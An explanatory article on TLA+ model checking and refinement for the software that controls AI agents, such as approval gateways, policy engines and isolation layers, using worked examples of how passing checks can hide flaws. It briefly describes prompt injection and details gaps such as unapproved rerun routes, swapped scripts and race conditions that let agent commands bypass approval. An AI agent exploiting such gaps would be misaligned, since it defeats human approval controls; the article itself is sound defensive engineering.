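# Drift between formal models and implementation code in security-critical AI infrastructure

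## Formal models, production code and the argument that connects them

A formal model of a software system describes mathematically the states the system can be in and the steps between them. Engineers write formal models to find mistakes in a design, using a tool called a model checker to search the model for any run that reaches a forbidden state. Some now do this for the programs that secure AI systems by controlling which commands an AI agent may run, which tools it may call and who may read the data that passes through it.

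The model checker examines the formal model, but users depend on the production code, the program that handles real requests, written in Rust, TypeScript or another language. The model and the code can differ from the start, or they can agree at first and diverge later because programmers change one without updating the other. This later divergence is called drift. A passing check therefore supports a claim about the running system only when combined with further claims about the policy, the code and the environment where it runs.

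### States, steps and invariants

A model describes only some aspect of a system, for some purpose, as Leslie Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, an introduction to the modelling language he developed. In TLA+, a state gives a value to every variable in the model, a step is a pair of consecutive states, and a behaviour is a sequence of states that represents one complete run. Two formulas determine which behaviours the model permits. The initial condition specifies the possible starting states, and the next-state relation specifies the possible steps.

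Suppose, to take an invented case, that a gateway stands between an AI agent and a computer, and that it may run a command only after a person has approved it. The model needs three sets: P, the commands the agent has requested; A, those a person has approved; and R, those the gateway has run. All three start empty. With a prime marking a variable's value after the step, the permitted steps for a command c are these, and each leaves the other two sets as they were:

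- Request(c): P′ = P ∪ {c}
- Approve(c): c ∈ P, and A′ = A ∪ {c}
- Run(c): c ∈ A, and R′ = R ∪ {c}

The approval rule becomes R ⊆ A, which means that every command that has run is among the approved ones. A property is any statement that the model or the code must satisfy. An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state, as this one must. Real invariants are often just as short. For example, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a security analysis of the protocols AI agents use to call tools and one another, includes an invariant requiring that the credentials of every closed session have been revoked.

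A specification consists of a model and its properties, though Lamport notes that TLA+ models themselves are usually called specifications. *Specula* (2026), which describes a system for generating TLA+ from existing code, separates the model from its properties. This distinction matters when determining exactly what a tool has checked.

Zheng and Zhang give the standard form in which TLA+ packs a model into one formula:

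Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

The box means "always". A behaviour satisfies the formula if it begins in a state that meets the initial condition and if every step either obeys the next-state relation or leaves all the variables unchanged. Allowing unchanged steps makes the model much easier to compare with code. Between an approval and a run, a real gateway parses messages, writes log lines and opens network connections. These actions don't change P, A or R, so they can all count as unchanged steps in the model.

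### Checking, testing and proving

TLC is the model checker that engineers most often use with TLA+. It starts from the initial states, computes every state one step away, checks the invariants on each, and repeats this from the new states until it finds no more. The search ends only if the model is finite, so the engineer sets bounds, such as two users or three messages. Each command in the gateway above is unrequested, requested, approved or run, so the gateway has 16 reachable states with two commands and 4¹⁰, a little over a million, with ten.

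If TLC finds no violation within the bounds, the check passes, or is "green". If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of states that led there. For example, if an engineer weakens the condition on Run from c ∈ A to c ∈ P, TLC reports a run of two steps, a request and then an execution, with nothing approved. Such a deliberately faulty variant is called a negative model, and it shows that the invariant can fail. This test is useful because a checker will also pass a specification that asserts nothing. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the automatic writing of TLA+, discusses this problem, which is usually called vacuity.

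Testing works on the code itself, which is a great advantage because no separate model has to match the code, but a test suite covers only a tiny fraction of the possible runs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example of a bug that testing missed. One engineer had tested the replication mechanism of the DynamoDB database with simulated message loss, duplication and reordering, stressed it for long periods on real hardware, and written informal proofs. The model checker TLC then found an interleaving of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest run that exhibited the bug took 35 steps, and design reviews and code reviews had also failed to catch it.

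*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) explains that TLC examines every reachable state of a finite version of a specification, while a companion tool, TLAPS, supports machine-checked proofs about infinite-state ones. Proofs can also cover code, but they can take a lot of work. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported in 2026 that verifying one deliberately small component of AWS's hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, had taken about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs, and some of the component's functions were not yet covered. By comparison, AWS engineers reported in 2015 that colleagues had got useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks of starting to learn it.

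The quicker method does not verify the code. Engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the program implements the verified design, and the 2015 article's answer is "we do not know." It defends the practice anyway, because coding mistakes are very unlikely to cancel out design mistakes, so a correct design is a necessary first step. This is a fair defence of modelling, but it is not evidence about any particular program. The answer has since improved, as *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 follow-up by Brooker and Desai, describes a tool that compares logs from running systems with the formal design.

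### The software in question

A large language model cannot act on the outside world by itself. Another program reads its output and invokes tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong at this step, because an attacker can steer the model itself by planting instructions in a document or web page. "Security-critical AI infrastructure" covers the programs that apply such controls and those that protect the underlying data and model weights.

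An agent gateway passes an agent's commands to a computer and can hold some of them back. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes a gateway that can require both an allowlist entry and live approval.

A policy engine authorises tool calls one at a time. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* compares every request that passes through a gateway with written rules, some of them in the Cedar policy language. A rule may refer to earlier events in the session, for instance by requiring an approval before a transfer. *AgentCap* (2026), a research design, also checks where each argument of a call came from, so a policy can permit a payment the user asked for but reject a recipient that an attacker has hidden in a document.

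The hypervisor component with the 330,000 lines of proof is an isolation layer, which keeps workloads that share a machine from reading or altering one another's data. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it mediates all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices.

Confidential inference means running an AI model so that the company hosting it can read neither the user's data nor the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual design. The computation runs in a trusted execution environment, a region of a machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware signs an attestation, which is a statement of which code is running there, and a key service releases decryption keys only to code whose attestation matches its rules. A ledger can add a record that nobody can later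 rewrite. Microsoft's *Azure offerings* lists a ledger built on its Confidential Consortium Framework, and *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) presents another that registers code updates to confidential services so that customers and auditors can find out what ran.

In all of these, a rare sequence of events can be enough for an attack to succeed, and attackers will look for one. Brooker and Desai single out authorisation and virtualisation as boundaries where full proofs can be worth the considerable effort.

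### Five premises

The inference from a green check to a secure system has the following form.

1. The property expresses the intended security policy.
2. The model satisfies the property, within adequate bounds.
3. The code conforms to the model.
4. The property is of a kind that carries over from a model to conforming code.
5. The deployed system is that code, running under the model's environment assumptions.

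Therefore the running system obeys the policy.

In premise 2, bounds are adequate if any violation that could occur in a larger system would already show up within them. In premise 3, conformance means that every behaviour of the code corresponds to some behaviour that the model permits. Its mathematical form is refinement, which uses a mapping f from states of the code to states of the model. For the gateway, f keeps track of which commands are requested, approved and run, and discards everything else. The code refines the model if, for every behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the code, the sequence f(s₀), f(s₁), f(s₂), … satisfies Spec. Premise 2 gives R ⊆ A in every state of every such sequence, so no state of the code corresponds to one in which an unapproved command has run. Conformance does not require the code to produce every behaviour that the model permits, so a gateway that refuses every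 command also conforms.

Engineers seldom prove refinement for a large program. More often, they record a trace, which is a log, usually partial, of one behaviour of the real code, and check whether it matches some behaviour of the model. *Specula* calls this trace validation and treats it as the common way to check conformance. The evidence it provides for premise 3 comes only from the recorded runs.

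The environment assumptions in premise 5 are whatever the model relies on about configuration, network, operators, compiler or hardware. They overlap with the trusted base, which is everything unverified that must be correct for a verification result to hold. Even the proofs for the AWS hypervisor component depend on assumptions, which Saidi says include the Rust compiler and the hardware.

The argument looks valid, so if the check is green and the system is insecure, at least one premise is false. The check itself bears on premise 2 alone, and even there someone must judge the bounds. The gateway shows how each premise can fail without disturbing it:

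- Premise 1: if the policy was one run per approval, an attacker can repeat an approved payment a thousand times and never violate R ⊆ A, since a set does not count repetitions.
- Premise 2: if approvals carry numbers that start again after three requests, a check limited to two commands never reaches the state in which an old approval matches a new command.
- Premise 3: if the production gateway has a maintenance route that runs commands without looking up approvals, and the model has no such route, TLC explores a safer system than the one in use.
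- Premise 4: if the model lets the gateway refuse a request with either of two error messages, and the code chooses between them according to a secret, every run is one the model permits and the choice of message still gives the secret away.
- Premise 5: if an operator installs the right code and switches approvals off in the configuration file, commands run unapproved on a system that the model never described.

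The fourth case is the least intuitive. Lamport points out that TLA+ and its tools deal with properties of a single behaviour, which must hold for every behaviour the model permits. Secrecy often requires comparing behaviours to determine whether an observer could tell a run with one secret from a run with another. Chong and colleagues define the confidentiality of their hypervisor component through this kind of comparison, so premise 4 concerns properties that isolation layers exist to provide.

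Premise 1 also fails easily, because people can misunderstand the formal statements they write. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The rule looks stricter because it has more conditions, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded, now qualifies for the discount.

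*An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) gives some evidence of where such arguments fail in practice. It reports sixteen bugs in systems that had formal proofs of their implementations. Two were in the specifications, a failure of premise 1. By far the largest group came from assumptions about the components around the verified code, which fall under premise 5. The sample is small, and the proofs for these systems covered the code itself. A gateway with a checked model but no such proof is open to the same failures, and also to failures of premise 3.

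### Abstraction gap, drift and coding error

Premise 3 can come under strain in ways that call for different repairs.

An abstraction gap is a difference between the model and the code that exists because the model deliberately leaves something out. The gateway model treats a command as a bare symbol c. Suppose the real command is the name of a script, and someone replaces the script's contents after a person has approved it. The gateway then runs text that the approver never saw, under a valid approval. The model cannot represent this because it does not include files. Every useful model has gaps of this kind, and most are harmless. Gaps can also produce false counterexamples, and Zheng and Zhang use a separate label for those that arise from an unsupported assumption in the model and correspond to no real vulnerability.

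Drift requires a change. Suppose the gateway and its model agreed in March. In June a programmer adds a button that reruns a failed command with edited arguments, and the new function skips the approval lookup because the original command had already passed it. Nobody edits the model, so TLC checks the same file every night and still reports no errors.

A plain coding error can make the program differ from the model without any deliberate omission or later change. Suppose the programmer means to implement the condition c ∈ A exactly, but looks up approvals by the user's identifier instead of the command's, so that one approval allows everything that user's agent requests. The program has been wrong since its first release, although the design is right. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026), an account of modelling a protocol for distributed leases, observes that messaging code, control flow and concrete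 data types can each introduce a bug into a correct algorithm.

A harmless omission from a model can become unsafe as the system changes. If the first version of the gateway ran only a fixed set of built-in commands, leaving file contents out of the model did no harm. Once a later release accepts scripts, the same omission hides an attack, even though the line of the model that treats a command as a bare symbol has not changed.

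## What a passing model check establishes

A passing model check supports premise 2 only to the extent that its bounds are adequate. Premise 1 requires the listed invariants to express the intended policy, and no search can determine whether they do.

### How TLC searches a model

Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe the algorithm. TLC keeps a queue of states whose successors it has not yet computed, and a set that records every state it has found. To save space, the set holds only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, a number that TLC computes from the state's contents, with a pointer to the state that came before it. The search runs as follows:

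1. TLC computes every state that satisfies the initial condition, checks the invariants on each, and puts them in the queue.
2. It removes the state at the front of the queue and computes all the states one step away. If there are none, it reports a deadlock, unless the engineer has switched deadlock detection off.
3. It looks up the fingerprint of each successor in the set. If the fingerprint is already there, TLC discards the successor as a repeat.
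4. If the fingerprint is new, TLC checks the invariants on the successor, and stops with an error if one fails.
5. If they all hold, TLC adds the fingerprint to the set. It then adds the state to the end of the queue, provided the state satisfies the constraint.
6. When the queue is empty, the search is complete.

The constraint in step 5 is a formula the engineer supplies to keep the search finite, such as "no message queue holds more than three messages". TLC still checks the invariants on a state that breaks the constraint, but it never computes the states that could follow it.

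TLC adds new states to the end of the queue, so it processes every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. This breadth-first search makes the counterexample as short as possible, though Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC runs a single worker thread. To print the counterexample, TLC follows the pointers back to an initial state, which gives a list of fingerprints, and then repeats the search along that list to recover the states. TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* lists the same main parts in the current program.

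TLC has a simulation mode for models too large to check exhaustively. It starts from an initial state, picks successors at random until it reaches a maximum length, then starts over. This reaches deep states with little computation, but it never covers everything. If only one sequence of 35 steps leads to a bug, and each step has two possible successors, a random run finds the bug about once in 34 billion attempts.

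Yu and colleagues built TLC to find errors, and they thought the systems they were interested in were too large and complicated for a model checker to verify completely. Their largest early test was an 1,800-line specification of a protocol that keeps a multiprocessor's memory caches consistent. The specification had infinitely many reachable states, and checking a bounded version with about 12 million took seven and a half hours. TLC found about two dozen errors in the specification, two of which were also in the hardware design.

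### A worked example: a cap on pairing requests

Suppose a gateway makes unknown senders request permission before they can message an agent, a procedure called pairing. The gateway stores each request until the owner decides on it, and should never hold more than K requests at once. OpenClaw makes a similar claim about its own pairing store, but the model below is an original illustration and much simpler than a real store.

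```
---- MODULE PairingCap ----
EXTENDS Naturals, FiniteSets
CONSTANTS Requesters, K
VARIABLE status

Stored == {r \in Requesters : status[r] = "stored"}
Init   == status = [r \in Requesters |-> "idle"]

\* Atomic version: check and write in one step
Request(r) ==
  /\ status[r] = "idle"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] =
       IF Cardinality(Stored) < K THEN "stored" ELSE "refused"]

\* Split version: check first, write later
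Check(r) ==
  /\ status[r] = "idle"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] =
       IF Cardinality(Stored) < K THEN "checked" ELSE "refused"]
Write(r) ==
  /\ status[r] = "checked"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "stored"]

NextAtomic == \E r \in Requesters : Request(r)
NextSplit  == \E r \in Requesters : Check(r) \/ Write(r)

CapHolds == Cardinality(Stored) <= K
====
```

There are N requesters, each with a status that starts as "idle". The invariant CapHolds states that Cardinality(Stored), the number of requests in the store, is at most K. Both versions reach states where every requester has an answer and nothing more can happen, so the engineer must switch deadlock detection off.

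With K = 1 and N = 2, the atomic version has five reachable states. Both requesters start idle, which is one state. After one step, the store holds one of the two requests, which gives two more states. After another step, the store has rejected the other request, which gives the last two. The store never holds two requests, so the check passes.

The split version has 11 reachable states:

| Steps from the start | States (requester 1, requester 2) |
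|---|---|
| 0 | (idle, idle) |
| 1 | (checked, idle), (idle, checked) |
| 2 | (stored, idle), (idle, stored), (checked, checked) |
| 3 | (stored, refused), (refused, stored), (stored, checked), (checked, stored) |
| 4 | (stored, stored) |

The last state breaks the cap because both requesters check while the store is empty, find room, and write. This is a race condition. An ordinary test that sends one request after another will never trigger it, since the first write comes before the second check. Random simulation finds this particular race easily, because half of all runs end in the violating state if every possible next step is equally likely.

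The atomic version also shows how premise 1 can fail even though the check passes. Suppose the owner wants to hear from honest senders, and requester 1 is an attacker. In the state (stored, refused), the attacker's request has taken the only place, yet CapHolds is true. A real store could limit the damage by letting requests expire, but this model has no clock. Its invariant would also hold for a store that refused everybody.

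### Bounds and the small-scope hypothesis

If the engineer sets K = 2 and leaves N at 2, the split version passes with the same fault, because two requesters cannot put three requests into the store in any order of steps. In general, the race needs at least K + 1 requesters, and the shortest violation takes 2(K + 1) steps, one check and one write for each requester. An engineer who copies a production cap of three into the model and uses only three requesters will see the check pass on all 27 reachable states, although TLC would find an eight-step violation with a fourth requester.

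A production cap of 100 would require 101 requesters, giving the split version more than 10⁴⁸ states. The engineer can shrink K along with N, assuming that the store behaves the same with a cap of 1 as with a cap of 100. That seems safe for this model, where K appears only in a comparison, but it would be unsafe for a store that switched to a different data structure after fifty entries. The engineer could instead rewrite the model to record only how many requesters have each status. With 101 requesters, these counts have at most 182,104 combinations, so TLC could check the production cap directly. Apalache, which turns the search into logical constraints instead of listing states, is less help here because, according to *TLA+ model checking made symbolic* (2019), it also assumes fixed parameters.

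Engineers who check small models usually rely on the small-scope hypothesis, which Daniel Jackson made central to Alloy, the modelling language he designed. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* states it as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". A scope is a bound on the number of objects of each type.

There is decent evidence that bugs tend to show up in small models and short counterexamples. Alloy users have analysed the same design at several scopes and found, in retrospect, that a small one would have exposed every bug they knew of. Yu and colleagues could exhaustively check one specification of a processor's memory only with two processors that each issued at most one request, but this model still revealed an error. *Specula* reports counterexample lengths for 200 bugs that its models exposed in open-source systems, 187 of them found by breadth-first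 search. Across all 200, the median counterexample had 9 steps, and nine in ten had 18 or fewer.

A search that can reach only shallow bugs will find only shallow bugs, so these figures don't measure how many deeper ones remain. The shortest counterexample for the DynamoDB bug took 35 steps, nearly twice the ninetieth percentile in *Specula*. Counterexample length also differs from scope, since a handful of servers can produce a very long run.

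Evidence from small cases is more satisfying when it comes with an explanation of why they suffice. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) provides one for certain programs that walk through lists and trees, by proving that any input that makes such a program fail must be small. The explanation applies to programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller version of their input, but the paper does not yet give a simple rule for recognising these programs from their text. Momtahan looks for a threshold instead. For some formulas, if no counterexample exists at a certain scope, none exists at any scope. In the split pairing model, for a fixed K, the threshold is N = K + 1.

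The hypothesis is too weak to support premise 2 in a security argument because it covers only most bugs, and an attacker needs just one of the rest. It also sets no threshold for a sufficient scope. The pairing model shows that whether a scope is sufficient can depend more on the relation between two parameters than on the size of either.

### Checks that pass for bad reasons

A check can also pass because the search never reached the situation the property describes. *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant* (Helwer, 2018) gives a real example from an access-control model. Each step was supposed to either grant or revoke a user's permission to use a device, but Helwer had typed "and" where he meant "or". A single step then had to add a device to a user's permissions and remove it at once, which is impossible, so no permission ever changed. TLC reported no error, although Helwer had written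 a property to catch such mistakes, which required that some user eventually gain access to some device.

As Ron Pressler suggested in reply, the explanation is in the specification's fairness conditions, which require a step to happen eventually if it stays possible. Helwer's conditions required grants and revocations to happen eventually, but his next-state relation prevented them. No behaviour satisfied both, so the specification was equivalent to "false", which implies any property. Helwer found the mistake only by looking at TLC's coverage statistics, which count how often each kind of step occurs.

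This was an extreme case, as Stephan Merz told him in the same discussion, and less drastic ones are harder to detect. Many security properties take the form "if A, then B", for example "if an administrator's command has run, then a second administrator approved it". If the model contains no administrators, A is never true, so the property holds in every state.

A constraint can also remove the bad states. Suppose an engineer adds a constraint to speed up the split pairing model: at most one requester can have the status "checked". TLC generates the state (checked, checked), finds that the cap still holds there, and doesn't explore the state's successors because the constraint fails. Every path to the violation goes through that state, so TLC reports no error. But a constraint identical to CapHolds would not hide the violation in this model, because TLC checks the invariant on a state before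 it applies the constraint.

Sometimes the search is adequate but the list of invariants is too short. Adding invariants may not be enough to fix this. The pairing model gives each requester a single status, so no state can contain two stored requests from the same sender, and an invariant forbidding duplicates could never fail. Exploring more states would not help either. The engineer would first have to change the model's variables so that they can represent duplicate requests.

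Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, are harder to check than invariants. A finite run can show that an invariant is violated, but a violation of "every request eventually gets an answer" may be an infinite run in which the answer never comes. Engineers often speed up TLC with two techniques that can interfere with the search for such runs.

The first device, symmetry, lets TLC treat states that differ only in the names of interchangeable requesters as a single state, which reduces the split version from 11 states to 7. *Symmetry and Liveness* (Lamport, 2015) explains that this is safe for invariants as long as both the model and the invariant are symmetric. The invariant "Requester 1 is never refused" is not symmetric, because it treats the two requesters differently. It is false in the pairing model, but TLC may miss the violation by keeping only the state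 in which the store refused requester 2. For liveness, TLC can miss a violation even when the model and the property are both symmetric. The course notes *Specifying Liveness in TLA+* explain that once TLC has merged two equivalent states, a system that switches back and forth between them looks like one that is standing still, so TLC can overlook the unproductive loop.

A state constraint can prevent TLC from checking a liveness property. *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)* (Vanlightly, 2023) describes a model in which he had used a constraint to limit a generation counter to 3. Every behaviour eventually reached that value, and TLC stopped exploring there. This left no infinite behaviours, so TLC did not apply the liveness check to any behaviour. TLC did warn him about combining state constraints with liveness checking.

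Engineers can avoid some of this by checking few liveness properties. In *Specula*, 99.1% of the generated invariants are safety properties, which forbid something bad from happening, and the system mostly relies on deadlock detection for the rest. Deadlock detection finds systems that stop but misses those that keep taking steps without making progress. To catch these, *Specula* checks liveness formulas directly on the few models small enough to explore exhaustively.

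### Fingerprint collisions

Step 3 of the search has a small flaw because two different states can have the same fingerprint. When they do, TLC discards the second as a repeat, without checking the invariants on it or exploring the states that follow it. In the post quoted above, Lamport compares such a collision to an extra symmetry reduction based on a symmetry the model doesn't have.

The risk is easy to estimate if fingerprints behave like random 64-bit numbers. Among n states there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/2⁶⁴, so the chance of at least one collision is roughly n²/2⁶⁵ while that number is small. For n = 10⁸:

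(10⁸)² / 2⁶⁵ ≈ 10¹⁶ / (3.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 0.0003

Ten times as many states make the risk a hundred times larger, so a billion states give about 0.03.

TLC prints its own estimate of the collision risk, which is usually higher than the estimate from pairs. Replying to McCauliff's *Fingerprint collision probability?* (2019), Markus Kuppe, one of TLC's developers, gives the formula as d(g − d)/2⁶⁴, where g is the number of states TLC generated and d is the number of distinct ones. The factor g − d counts every repeat as a possible collision, although nearly all are true repeats. *Specula*'s search of one module of CometBFT, a program that keeps replicated servers in agreement, generated 1.9 billion states, of which 393 million were distinct. For this search, Kuppe's formula gives a risk of about 3%, and the estimate from pairs is about 0.4%.

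A collision does harm only if the lost state breaks an invariant or lies on every route to a state that does. Kuppe's remedy is to rerun the check with a different seed for the hash function. If two independent runs each have a 3% risk of a collision, both will have one about once in a thousand times, and even then a violation is missed only if both runs lose it. A badly chosen N is a much bigger worry. Neither estimate covers faults in TLC itself or mistakes in the model, which every run would repeat whatever its seed.

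### Coverage, negative models and mutation

Merz calls it mandatory to inspect the coverage statistics and the number of distinct states. This takes a minute and would expose Helwer's mistake, since both kinds of step had a count of zero. It would not expose the over-tight constraint on the pairing model, where checks and writes both occur many times but the model checker never explores two checks before a write. A race depends on the order of steps, which coverage statistics don't show.

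Merz also recommends checking properties that should fail. Helwer could have asked TLC to confirm that no user ever has any permissions. A counterexample would have shown that the model can grant access, and a pass would have revealed the problem. For a property of the form "if A, then B", the engineer can ask TLC to confirm that A never happens. A violation shows that A is reachable, but perhaps only in one harmless situation.

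A negative model keeps the invariant but adds a realistic fault that TLC is expected to find. The split version of the pairing store is a negative model for the atomic version, and OpenClaw also pairs its own cap check with a negative model. Running both versions tests the bounds as well as the invariant. With K = 2 and N = 2, for example, both versions pass. The split version should have failed, so its pass is a sign that two requesters are too few, which the engineer could not have learned from the atomic version alone.

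A negative model has to fail for the intended reason. With deadlock detection on, TLC reports an error for the split version at K = 2 and N = 2 because the model deadlocks once both requests are in the store. A script that checks only for an error would record this as the expected failure, even though the model never exceeded the cap. An engineer should therefore check which property failed and read the counterexample. Even then, a negative model covers only one anticipated fault. It gives no assurance about other faults, and the correct and faulty versions can share the same omission.

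Mutation uses a program to make many small changes to the model, such as swapping "and" for "or" or deleting a condition, so the engineer does not have to think of them. TLC then checks each variant, or mutant. In the atomic pairing model, changing "< K" to "≤ K" lets in one request too many, and TLC finds the violation in two steps when K = 1 and N = 2. Another mutant deletes the condition that the requester is idle. A sender whose request is in a full store can then ask again, and the store changes that sender's status from "stored" to "refused". The pending request is lost, but the mutant passes because the cap still holds. The missing property is that a repeated request must not cancel the first.

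Somebody must look at every mutant that passes, because many are harmless. Small changes also do not resemble all real mistakes. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) tests the assumption behind mutation, that programmers' errors are mostly small departures from correct code, by trying to reproduce real bugs through repeated mutations. Most bugs needed only a few mutations, but 20% of the non-trivial ones needed more than 20. The work concerns program code, and the proportion for models could differ, but it suggests that a specification can reject every one-step mutant and still miss a more complicated design error.

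### Proof by inductive invariant

All the checks so far bound N and K. An engineer can remove these bounds by proving that the invariant holds for every N and K. The usual method is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves, whatever state the step begins in.

For the atomic pairing store, CapHolds is already inductive. The store starts empty, and a step adds a request only if the store holds fewer than K, so it never holds more than K, however many requesters there are.

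Most designs need an invariant stronger than the property being proved. Suppose a programmer repairs the split version by making each successful check reserve a place, so that the check counts both "checked" and "stored" requesters. The cap now holds in every reachable state, but CapHolds is no longer inductive. With K = 1, the state (stored, checked) satisfies CapHolds, but a single write from that state violates it. The repaired store never reaches that state, but a proof by induction cannot use this fact until the invariant excludes the state. The stronger invariant "at most K requesters are checked or stored" excludes it and still implies the cap. A check preserves this invariant because it counts reservations, and a write preserves it because it only moves a requester from "checked" to "stored".

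Finding the stronger statement is the hard part. *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), a study of a protocol that arranges computers in a ring, explains that an inductive invariant must be strong enough that every operation starts from a well-structured state and weak enough that every operation preserves it. These requirements are in tension, and a very long search for an alternative to one of the invariant's conditions failed.

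Model checking is useful because it quickly eliminates false candidate invariants. *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016), which continues the work on Chord, reports that only long exploration with a model revealed that the obvious invariants were insufficient. Its automated analysis covers identifier spaces of up to nine positions, so larger rings need a separate argument.

An unbounded proof establishes premise 2 for the property the engineer chose, but not premises 1 or 3. If the code reads the count in one database transaction and inserts the request in another, the store can exceed its cap even though the theorem is still true.

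## Which properties carry over from a model to conforming code

Suppose an engineer has proved that the pairing store never exceeds its cap, for any number of requesters, and that the code conforms to the model. Premise 4 then requires the cap to be the kind of property that carries over to conforming code. The cap does carry over, as does every other invariant. Secrecy often doesn't carry over, so a service can leak a secret even though it conforms to a model that protects it.

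### Refinement mappings

Let M be the set of behaviours the model permits and C the set of behaviours the code can produce. With f as the mapping from code states to model states, applied to each state of a behaviour in turn, refinement means that:

f(C) ⊆ M

Behaviours can be infinitely long, and there can be infinitely many of them, so an engineer cannot check them one by one. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, give four conditions that together guarantee refinement:

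1. f preserves everything that is visible from outside the system.
2. f maps every initial state of the code to an initial state of the model.
3. Whenever the code can step from s to t, either the model can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
4. f maps every behaviour of the code to one that meets the model's liveness requirements.

Conditions 2 and 3 allow a proof by induction, usually called forward simulation. The code starts in a state that matches the model, and every step preserves the match, so the engineer can examine one kind of step at a time. When f(s) = f(t), the code has taken a stuttering step, which leaves the model's state unchanged.

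Suppose the production gateway runs a command by looking up its approval in a database, starting a process, and then marking the command as done. If f puts a command into R when its process starts, then starting the process corresponds to Run(c), and the lookup and final database update are stuttering steps. Condition 3 then requires c to be in A when the process starts. The code checked this one step earlier, so the engineer also needs the invariant that a command has an approval whenever the code is about to start its process. Such invariants can take up much of a refinement proof, as they did for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013, *seL4*).

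The choice of f also matters, so a claim that code refines a model means little until someone has read f. Suppose the engineer puts a command into R only when the database marks it as done. If the gateway crashes just after starting a process, R omits a command that has run, yet conditions 2 and 3 can still hold. An even worse f maps every state of the code to the model's initial state. Every step is then a stuttering step, so any program satisfies conditions 2 and 3. Condition 1 rules out both mappings, provided the engineer counts the commands that have run as externally visible.

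Sometimes correct code has no suitable f. In the model, R contains every command that has ever run, but a real gateway might delete its records after 30 days, and then nobody can compute R from its current state. The engineer can fix this by adding a history variable to the description of the code, which records past events without affecting what the program does. The opposite problem arises when a hidden choice, such as which worker will run a command, happens earlier in the model than in the code. The engineer can handle this with a prophecy variable, which holds a guess of the code's later choice.

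Abadi and Lamport prove that if the code implements the model and three technical hypotheses hold, adding history and prophecy variables makes a refinement mapping possible. For safety properties, writing the specifications properly is enough to meet these hypotheses, but they did not know whether anything similar held for arbitrary liveness properties. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding such variables to TLA+ specifications.

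### Why properties of single behaviours carry over

Let φ be the set of behaviours that satisfy some property, and suppose the model satisfies it, so that M ⊆ φ. The proof that conforming code satisfies it too takes three lines:

1. Take any behaviour b of the code. By conformance, f(b) ∈ M.
2. The model satisfies the property, so M ⊆ φ.
3. Therefore f(b) ∈ φ.

The gateway's approval rule, R ⊆ A, is one case. The proof's only assumption about φ is that it classifies behaviours one at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) identifies access control as such a property because each operation either respects the requester's rights or does not. The approval rules of agent gateways and the authorisation rules of policy engines therefore satisfy premise 4. So does another example from the paper, that a system must not write to the network after reading a file, which would be a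 plausible rule for an agent that handles confidential documents.

Liveness properties also classify behaviours one at a time, so the proof covers them, but conformance is harder to establish. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) explains that a next-state relation specifies which steps may occur, but not which steps must. A gateway that freezes after its first approval takes no forbidden step. To conclude that every approved command eventually runs, the engineer needs a fairness condition in the model and code that implements it, as condition 4 requires.

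Suppose the model's fairness condition requires each approved command c to run eventually if Run(c) stays possible. A gateway that always runs the most recently approved command can violate this condition even though the model permits each of its steps, because an old command waits forever if new approvals keep arriving. If the condition required only that some approved command run eventually, the same gateway would satisfy it, but the engineer could no longer conclude that every approved command eventually runs.

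Checking that each step is permitted isn't enough to establish condition 4. A typical proof finds a quantity that must keep shrinking, such as the number of commands ahead of c in a queue. Even then, "eventually" has no deadline, so a gateway that runs every command a year late still has the property.

### The refinement paradox

A model may have a secret bit h and one public output that can be 0 or 1 whatever the value of h. An observer who knows only this learns nothing about h from the output. Code that always outputs h conforms to the model, because the model allows either output, but anyone who knows how the code behaves can read h from the output.

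| Secret | Outputs the model permits | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The model permits both of the code's behaviours, so the code conforms, with f as the identity function. But the output now reveals the entire one-bit secret. Trace validation would accept every log this program could produce, because the model permits each individual run.

This is the refinement paradox, which computer scientists usually trace to Jeremy Jacob's work in the late 1980s. John McLean developed the theory behind it, and Clarkson and Schneider credit him with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of sets of behaviours. In their version of the example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the secret.

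The paradox arises because "or" in a model can mean either that the programmer is free to choose an outcome or that the running system will keep both outcomes possible. Refinement relies on the first meaning, but the secrecy argument is valid only under the second. For example, the model may allow the gateway to refuse a request with either "no such file" or "access denied". If the code chooses between them according to whether the file exists, an agent can discover which files exist in a directory it has no right to read.

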